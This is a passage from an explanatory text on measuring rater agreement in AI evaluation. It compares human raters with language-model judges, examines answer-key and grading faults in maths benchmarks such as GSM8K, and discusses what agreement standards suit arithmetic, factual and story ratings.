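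Reidsma and Carletta suggest that researchers who suspect a pattern run a similar simulation with the kind and amount of disagreement they expect in their own data. They also recommend checking agreement on the distinctions the program will use. If a developer plans to merge "good" and "excellent" into one category, it doesn't matter that raters confuse the two.

Every item in the simulation had a right label, which is an important limitation for subjective questions. When 60% of readers like a story and 40% do not, the minority's ratings are not mistakes. A program trained on majority votes will learn only that people like the story, so a developer who wants to predict how divided readers will be needs to train it on the individual ratings.

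### What a good AI judge can score

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its ratings with people's, so noise in the human ratings limits how well even a perfect judge can score. If single human ratings have a reliability of 0.48, a judge that always gave the true shared opinion would correlate with one person's ratings at only about 0.69 (the square root of 0.48).

The 0.48 comes from MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversations in which people say which of two chatbots did better. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) analysed 761 comparisons with at least two human verdicts and found an alpha of 0.478. They also ran three open language models as judges, three times each.

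| Judge | Alpha with people | Alpha with its own other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Qwen 3 agrees with people nearly as well as they agree with each other (0.43 compared with 0.48), though both scores are far below a cut-off of 0.80. Some of Qwen 3's shortfall comes from its own inconsistency, since it gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

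Averaging helps AI judges as well. On a separate test of whether summaries contained factual errors, taking the majority of three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6%, and the other two models improved by more than two percentage points. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off the randomness in the models' output so that a judge would give the same answer every time, accuracy was slightly lower than in a typical single run.

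### Items that divide people

A model used as a judge can appear as good as a person mainly because people disagree so much. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Correlation* with sentence pairs from two datasets, MNLI and SNLI. For each pair, five people had decided whether the second sentence was true, false or neither, assuming the first was true. The researchers compared the majority human answer with the majority answer from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, over repeated runs.

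| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, all | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MNLI, people unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MNLI, people most divided | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| SNLI, all | 100% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| SNLI, people unanimous | 55% | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| SNLI, people most divided | 15% | 0.03 | 0.37 |

Over all the items, the judge seems about as good as a person, but it does much better than people on the items that divide them and much worse on the items where they are unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern for ratings of summaries in *SummEval*. For coherence, a judge based on Mistral Large had an overall alpha of 0.49 with the human median, close to the 0.55 between people. Its alpha fell to 0.35 on summaries that all three experts scored identically.

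Even a judge that guesses at random can look good on items that human raters disagree about. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their agreement is 0%, but a random answer always matches one of them. In simulations, Elangovan and colleagues found that when enough items were disputed, random labels could appear to match people better than people matched each other.

The comparison is unfair to the judge on unanimous items, though. People have an alpha of 1.00 there only because the researchers selected the items on which they agreed, and a new person would not match them perfectly either. If five people from one pool are unanimous on 55% of the SNLI items, a sixth person from that pool should match them on at least 86% of those items. The judge matched them on 80%, so it does appear to agree with them less often than a person would. For MNLI, the minimum for a sixth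 person is 87%, and the judge matched on 89%. The judge may still be worse than a person there, because a person might exceed the minimum, but the gap is much smaller than the alphas suggest.

The comparison favours the judge on the disputed items because alpha between people compares one person's ratings with another's, while the judge's alpha compares two majority votes, which are less noisy. Reporting unanimous and disputed items separately is still a good idea, but researchers should compare the judge with a person who did not help decide which items were unanimous.

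### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes a fairer comparison. The test leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the AI judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater did. The judge can agree slightly less and still pass, because it costs much less than a human rater. In experiments with six models on ten datasets, some models could replace human raters on some tasks.

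That test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human ratings for each, replaces one of them with the judge's rating and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if the researchers can be confident that it increases disagreement (one minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if alpha between people is 0.30, disagreement is 0.70, so alpha with the judge included must stay above 0.23.

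Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. High human agreement did not guarantee a pass. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human raters had an alpha of 0.90, but some passed on a dataset of chatbot preferences, where alpha was only 0.28.

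The researchers could check the test against correct answers on one dataset, which contains small photographs of objects with known labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree. Replacing one of three raters with a random guesser leaves only one of the three rater pairs entirely human, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. An alpha of 0.30 drops to 0.10, well below the minimum of 0.23, and the guesser fails. An alpha of 0.10 drops to about 0.03, which is above the minimum of 0.01. The guesser is then within the allowed margin, although a small sample may not show this with enough confidence for a pass. In simulations, Omar and colleagues found that random judges began to pass when human alpha was below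 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

This minimum is far lower than 0.67 because the test is only meant to show that a judge preserves whatever opinion people share. A pass justifies replacing a typical panel member with the judge, but it does not show that the panel's ratings are valid. A judge can also pass by following the larger of two groups of readers. Researchers who care about both groups can test the judge on each separately if they have at least three ratings per item from each group.

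### Choosing a judge for a purpose

The best judge also depends on how a developer will use its ratings. Suppose a company wants to remove any comment that at least 30% of people would call toxic. If 40% of people would call each of 100 comments toxic, a majority vote will label them all acceptable. An AI judge that never flags anything would match these labels perfectly, but it would let through all 100 comments that the company wanted to remove.

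Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose testing judges on the decisions developers will use them to make. For filtering, they measure how often the judge and the population of raters would make the same decision at the chosen threshold. For estimating how common toxic text is, they measure the difference between the judge's estimate and the human one. In their analysis, the judge that scored best on the usual tests could be among the worst for these purposes.

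They trace the problem partly to the forced choices described earlier. If a person and a judge would both accept either "yes" or "no" but tend to choose differently, the usual test counts the difference as the judge's error.

### AI judges that agree with each other

Some researchers avoid noisy human ratings by checking AI judges against each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* uses judges from five model families to score how well chatbots give emotional support, and reports an alpha of 0.91 for the five together. That passes any conventional cut-off. But on recorded conversations between people, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better.

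Noise in the human ratings explains some of this. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.45 between human raters, so even a perfect judge's scores would be expected to correlate at only about 0.67 with one person's ratings. The human scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, and the researchers attribute the 0.15 to this. They acknowledge that their checks do not replace a pilot in which people apply the same scoring instructions as the judges.

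Without such a pilot, the 0.91 cannot show whether the judges recognise good emotional support. Language models learn from much of the same text and can share preferences. If all five judges favoured replies that sound sympathetic, they would agree closely even if those replies comforted no one.

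## Should story ratings and arithmetic checks meet the same standard?

People who solve the same school maths problem nearly always get the same answer, but people who read the same story often disagree about how good it is. Asking for different evidence in each case makes more sense than applying one agreement cut-off to both, because a disagreement about a sum means that somebody made a mistake, while a disagreement about a story may not. But separate standards make it easier to excuse poor ratings, so they need safeguards.

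### Arithmetic

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published for testing language models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had workers solve the problems again and repaired those on which the answers differed. When workers then re-solved a smaller set, they still disagreed on about 1.7% of the problems. Because an answer can be almost any number, two people would rarely match by chance, so alpha would be about 0.98.

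That passes every conventional cut-off, but later checks found more faults than it suggests. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 of the test problems and looked at those where a strong language model disagreed with the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) took 300 and inspected each one that at least one of several models got wrong.

| Check | Problems | Wrong answers in the key | Badly written questions | Share with a fault |
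|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KisMATH* | 1,000 | 11 | 9 | 2% |
| Vendrow and colleagues | 300 | 1 | 26 | 9% |

The two checks found wrong answers in 11 of 1,000 problems and 1 of 300, rates that could easily differ by chance, but their rates of badly written questions differ almost tenfold. Vendrow and colleagues probably inspected a larger share of the problems because they used several models, which would explain part of the gap. But deciding whether a question is badly written also takes judgement, so people can disagree about the wording of an arithmetic problem even when they agree on the answer. A problem that begins with ten cow stalls and later refers to twenty is clearly badly written. It is harder to say whether a problem is ambiguous when most people would read it the same way.

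Vendrow and colleagues also produced GSM8K-Platinum, which *SWI* (2025) describes as a revision of the full test set that corrects wrong answers and removes badly written questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used its labels for 997 questions, 88 of which were labelled faulty. A specialist in mathematics assessment then found 16 more faulty questions.

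An arithmetic check can be wrong even when the answer key is correct, because the program that compares answers with the key can make mistakes. Truong and colleagues looked at the first 100 GSM8K questions on HELM, a public leaderboard, and found faults in about 30 of them. In 93% of those cases, the fault was in the grading. For example, the program accepted "7" but rejected "7.00" on one question.

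These faults matter most when models get nearly everything right. If one model answers 99% of the sound questions correctly and another 97%, the gap between them is much smaller than the share of faulty questions. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it. A reader would not have foreseen this change from an alpha of 0.98 between the people who solved the problems.

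Raw agreement can also overstate the reliability of arithmetic checks. *GSM-Plus* (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite GSM8K problems, and human annotators corrected 18.85% of the results. At least three annotators checked a tenth of the rewritten problems with 90% consistency, which the paper says demonstrates that the corrections are reliable. If the 90% means that pairs of annotators made the same decision about whether a problem needed correcting, they would have agreed on 69% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.67. They would also have disagreed on one problem in ten, which is a lot for school mathematics.

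### Harder mathematics

Agreement falls as the mathematics gets harder. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training read solutions written by language models and either identified the first wrong step or said there was none. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three experts gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three were unanimous on the solutions the researchers kept.

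| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 67% | 96% |
| MATH (competition level) | 59% | 92% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 85% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 48% | 80% |

Experts agree more easily on correct solutions partly because "no error" is a single answer, while for a faulty solution they have to choose which of several steps is wrong. But the number of steps does not explain the whole decline in agreement from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, since agreement on correct solutions fell too.

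Actual agreement was lower than the table suggests, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all of them for lack of agreement. The first three experts were unanimous on 66% of the retained solutions, or about 46% of the total. Even if two of the three had agreed on all the others, pairs of experts would have matched on an average of only 64% of all solutions. Correcting for chance can only lower that figure, so alpha with unordered labels would have been below 0.67.

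By Krippendorff's cut-offs, researchers should discard these judgements, even though the experts were well qualified and most of the questions had right answers. The experts disagreed mainly because the problems were difficult. They said they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and they still needed extra colleagues even with reference solutions. Some of the disagreement may also have been about standards, because the instructions counted a missing justification as an error and mathematicians can differ about how much justification a step needs.

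Zheng and colleagues avoided one source of disagreement by asking only for the first error. If a solution gives x as 2 when it should be 3, the later steps may follow correctly from the wrong number, and experts could disagree about whether those steps are right.

Checking only the final answers would take much less effort, but it works well only for easy problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step in GSM8K and 52% did in Omni-MATH. A researcher who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound therefore still needs a person or an automated system to read it.

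Answer keys are also less trustworthy for hard problems. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours or more. Expert mathematicians vetted them before publication, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

### Factual answers

Rating factual text can involve both questions with right answers and questions of degree. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that explains a university's rules on postponing exams. Three raters scored, from 0 to 2, the correctness and groundedness (whether the university's documents support the answer) of its answers to 43 questions. The groundedness figures exclude four questions that the system blocked.

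| Criterion | Alpha for ordered ratings | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.85 | 90% |
| Correctness | 0.69 | 0.52 | 56% |

The raters agreed less about correctness, even though every question came with a written model answer. They often split between a 1 and a 2, which suggests that they differed over how good an answer had to be for full marks. Suppose the model answer contains four facts and the chatbot gives three of them. Two raters may agree on which facts are present, but one awards a 2 because the student can act on the answer, while the other awards a 1 because something is missing.

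Agreement about facts varies widely between studies. Alpha was about 0.75 when raters checked summaries for particular facts, but only 0.37 when raters marked the exact words that were wrong in texts about weather and phones. In both studies, a researcher could settle most disputes by checking the source.

Comparisons between tasks can mislead if the coefficient makes agreement look high on every task. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two people rate each of 8,617 texts from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. Agreement was 0.89 for headlines, 0.87 for translations, 0.78 for summaries and 0.73 for paraphrases. They take the overall figure of 0.84 as a sign that the annotations are reliable and link the low score for paraphrases partly to subjectivity.

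These figures are values of r_wg, not alphas. r_wg compares the variance between raters with the largest variance the scale allows. Two people who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would score between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on how the researcher calculates the variance. The average rating was 4.33, so an overall index of 0.84 is weak evidence that raters could tell good texts from bad ones. The difference in r_wg between headlines and paraphrases is also hard to interpret, because headlines averaged 4.41 and paraphrases 3.84, and raters have less room to differ near the top of the scale.

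### Jokes and stories

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, studied which concepts one language model can explain to another, and collected published figures on how well people agree about the same concepts. They report that people reach moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that models struggle with. This is limited support for human ratings of creative work, because it covers only 37 concepts. Agreement was at least 0.40 on 28 of them and at least 0.80 on only 8.

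Spangher and colleagues also found figures for 679 concepts that models convey more easily, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. If "poorly" means below 0.40 in both groups, people agreed poorly on about half of all 716 concepts. The concepts come from creative and qualitative fields such as humour, fiction, news and peer review, so the figures do not show how well people agree about facts. They are also rough, because a language model searched for the studies and the studies used different coefficients. Here are some of the examples that Spangher and colleagues give:

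| Judgement | Coefficient | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the writer of a forum post discloses something personal | Kappa | 0.88 |
| Whether a television scene contains parody | Alpha | 0.82 |
| Whom a dark-humour meme targets | Kappa | 0.72 |
| How strongly a headline works as clickbait | Kappa | 0.21 |
| How original the premise of a joke is | Kappa | 0.19 |
| How much a joke makes people laugh | Alpha | 0.12 |

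People agreed well about what a text contains and badly about how strong, original or funny it is. Even within humour, they agreed much more about parody than about laughter. A researcher therefore has to base the standard on the question that raters answer, rather than on a judgement that humour as a whole is subjective.

Agreement on stories also varies with the quality being rated. The English teachers' ratings of GPT-2's stories had an alpha of 0.54 for relevance but close to zero for likability. The study of stories based on Persian proverbs reported 0.83 for creativity and 0.88 for faithfulness to the proverb, but those figures are for the average of three people's ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, single ratings would have had reliabilities of about 0.62 and 0.71, so only faithfulness would pass the 0.67 cut-off.

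### The case for a single cut-off

Some of these ratings would fail any conventional cut-off, and Carletta's argument that results can't be replicated without agreement is a serious reason to reject them. Krippendorff's 2019 advice comes close to setting one minimum, 0.667, for all data. A fixed minimum is easy to understand and hard to dismiss. It also gives a team a reason to improve vague instructions before blaming the task.

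However, the argument requires reproducible results, and a result is usually based on more than one rating. If 40 readers score two story generators and another 40 similar readers would produce the same ranking, the ranking is reproducible even if two individual readers often disagree. Defenders of a single cut-off could reasonably apply it to the averaged ratings instead, but they would then no longer be requiring alpha between individual raters to reach 0.67.

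A common cut-off is also not a uniform standard, because different coefficients rest on different assumptions and, as James points out, their values are not always comparable. The correctness ratings for the university chatbot reach 0.67 with one coefficient but not with another. James also notes that psychologists and medical researchers often treat intraclass correlations above 0.75 as strong, which is a third convention. The choice of texts can change alpha as well. Two teams that both report 0.70 may therefore have ratings of very different quality.

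The usual cut-offs for alpha, 0.67 and 0.80, are too lenient for arithmetic, where a calculator can settle every case. Suppose half the sums in a set are wrong, and two raters make mistakes independently and equally often. If their alpha is 0.67, each misjudges about 9% of the sums. At 0.80, each still misjudges about 5%, which would be unacceptable from a teacher marking the same sums.

James cites the proposal by Wong and colleagues to replace universal cut-offs with comparisons against a repeated study. Results must still be reproducible, but the expected level of agreement can depend on the task. This works best for subjective questions. For a sum, researchers can check which answers are right, so they don't need to ask whether a second group would give the same ones.

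### What to require for sums, proofs and facts

If raters disagree about a sum, the researchers should compute the answer and correct the wrong label. They should then report how often the raters were wrong, separating wrong sums that raters accepted from correct sums that they rejected. A rater who accepts everything can have a low overall error rate when few sums are wrong, but finds none of them. Checking against a computed answer also exposes mistakes that the raters share, which an agreement coefficient cannot detect.

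The acceptable error rate depends on how the ratings will be used. A team that needs raters to miss fewer than 1% of wrong sums can add known wrong sums to their work and count how many they miss. If the raters catch all 300, the team can be 95% confident that their true miss rate is below 1%. Catching 30 out of 30 would only show, with the same confidence, that it is below about 10%.

Nobody may be able to determine quickly whether a difficult proof is correct. Low agreement between experts is a reason to give them more time or bring in more experts, as Zheng and colleagues did, not to call the proof a matter of opinion. If experts still cannot agree, researchers should publish the number of unresolved proofs. Dropping these proofs makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes many of the hardest cases, and a program that does well on the rest may do badly on those.

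Errors in a generated report fall somewhere between a sum and a proof. A researcher can check an alleged error against the data, but cannot be sure that the raters found every error. The overlap between two raters helps here. If they search independently, the number of errors in the report is roughly

estimated errors = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

Suppose A finds 20 real errors, B finds 18, and they have 15 in common. Together they found 23, and the formula gives 24, so they probably missed about one. If they had only 6 in common, they would have found 32 together, but the estimate would be 60. Low agreement here means the published error count is much too low. The estimate is usually too low as well, because the formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, but both raters tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones.

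### What to require for stories

For a story, 0.67 may be out of reach even for perfectly careful raters. Repeat ratings make it possible to estimate the highest agreement that better care could achieve:

highest agreement between raters = agreement between raters / agreement of raters with themselves

Dividing by self-agreement takes error out of the total variance, leaving only quality, strictness and taste.

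The two imaginary groups of raters from the discussion of repeat ratings both had an agreement of 0.40. The group with different tastes had a self-agreement of 0.80, so its ceiling is 0.40/0.80, or 0.50. Better training in how to use the scale could remove differences in strictness, but this would raise the ceiling only to about 0.56. The group that made mistakes had a self-agreement of 0.52, so its ceiling is 0.77. Requiring an agreement of 0.67 would be fair for the group that made mistakes, but the group with different tastes could reach it only by changing the question, the texts or the readers.

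The ceiling is only as accurate as the estimate of self-agreement. If memory or a lasting misunderstanding inflates that estimate, the ceiling will be too low and the team will wrongly excuse low agreement between raters.

Reaching 0.67 would not prove much about story ratings either. Raters can get there by rewarding length, by discussing their scores, or because the researchers included some terrible stories. A team that wants to draw conclusions about story quality should provide other evidence:

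- **Stable raters.** Some of the raters score the same stories again after a couple of weeks and mostly repeat their scores.
- **Enough raters.** With an agreement of 0.40, averages of six raters have a reliability of 0.80, although single ratings remain at 0.40.
- **The full distribution.** Readers of the paper can see how many people gave each score.
- **A repeatable ranking.** The better system should still come out ahead with other raters and other stories.

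Researchers often test only half of the last requirement. They check whether the ranking would hold for a different sample of stories, but they should also resample the raters. Suppose readers on average rate one generator's stories 0.3 points higher than another's, but this preference varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With three raters, the standard error from differences in taste alone is 0.35, which is larger than the 0.3-point difference, and having them rate a thousand more stories would not reduce it. With 36 raters, it is 0.10.

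Even then, the result holds only for readers like those who took part. If the raters were students, for example, novelists might rate the stories differently.

### Splitting mixed criteria

Many criteria contain both a part that raters can check and a part that they can only judge. In *Taming our wild data*, van Enschot, Degand and colleagues (2024) recommend defining categories precisely and dividing the coding into smaller steps, which suits these criteria well. A team could split them as follows:

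| Criterion | Checkable part | Evaluative part |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of a chatbot's answer | Which facts from the model answer does it include, and is anything in it false? | Is the missing information important enough to lower the score? |
| Coherence of a story | Does any event contradict an earlier one? | Do the events lead convincingly to the ending? |
| Relevance to a prompt | Does the story contain the character and setting that the prompt asked for? | Does it make good use of the idea? |
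| Quality of a proof | Does each step follow from the ones before? | Is the explanation clear? |

The team can then hold the checkable part to a strict standard and correct mistakes in it, while treating the evaluative part like any other rating of quality. Separate scores are also more useful to a developer, because a drop in coherence from 3.9 to 3.6 might mean more contradictions or weaker endings, which need different fixes.

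Some evaluative questions become checkable once the team states a rule. The raters of the university chatbot, for example, could have given an answer a 2 only if it included every deadline and form in the model answer. This would probably have raised their agreement, but it would also have raised the risk of measuring the wrong thing, since a short answer with the one deadline that matters may serve a student better. Van Enschot and colleagues discuss this tension between reliability and validity. Splitting a criterion does not remove the tension. A story can be free of contradictions and still be dull. If the team reports only the checkable part of coherence because it has the higher alpha, it no longer measures coherence as most readers understand it.

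### Fixing the standard in advance

One objection to separate standards is that researchers will choose whichever one their data meet. They could call a criterion subjective after seeing a low alpha, or they could choose the coefficient that gives a higher value. For the chatbot's correctness ratings, a team could report either 0.69 or 0.52, depending on the coefficient, and justify either choice.

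Much of this freedom disappears if the team fixes its standard before it collects the ratings, ideally in a public registration with a date on it. For a comparison of two story generators, the plan might look like this:

1. The claim will be about which generator adult readers of fantasy prefer.
2. Forty such readers will each score ten stories from each generator.
3. Ten of them will score ten stories again after two weeks, and their self-agreement has to reach 0.70.
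4. The team will publish every rating, along with alpha for ordered ratings, but alpha has no pass mark.
5. The team will claim a preference only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero after resampling both readers and stories.

If the ratings miss the standard, the team should still publish them, but with a weaker claim or none. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* did something similar with the labels that missed its minimum.

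A team that doesn't know what level of self-agreement is realistic can run a pilot to find out, as long as it sets the standard before the main round and excludes the pilot ratings from the final analysis. The pilot is also the right time to check whether a criterion that seems subjective is just vague.

A team could register a very low standard, such as a minimum self-agreement of 0.20, and pass easily. But the plan has to explain why ratings of that quality would support the claim, and a reviewer can object before anyone knows the result. The reviewer can also object to the kind of standard, and should reject a plan that treats errors in medication doses as differences in taste.

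None of this helps with existing ratings, because people who reanalyse them can usually see the agreement figures before choosing a standard. For older data, the best protection is access to the individual ratings, which lets sceptical readers apply a stricter standard and check whether the conclusion still holds.
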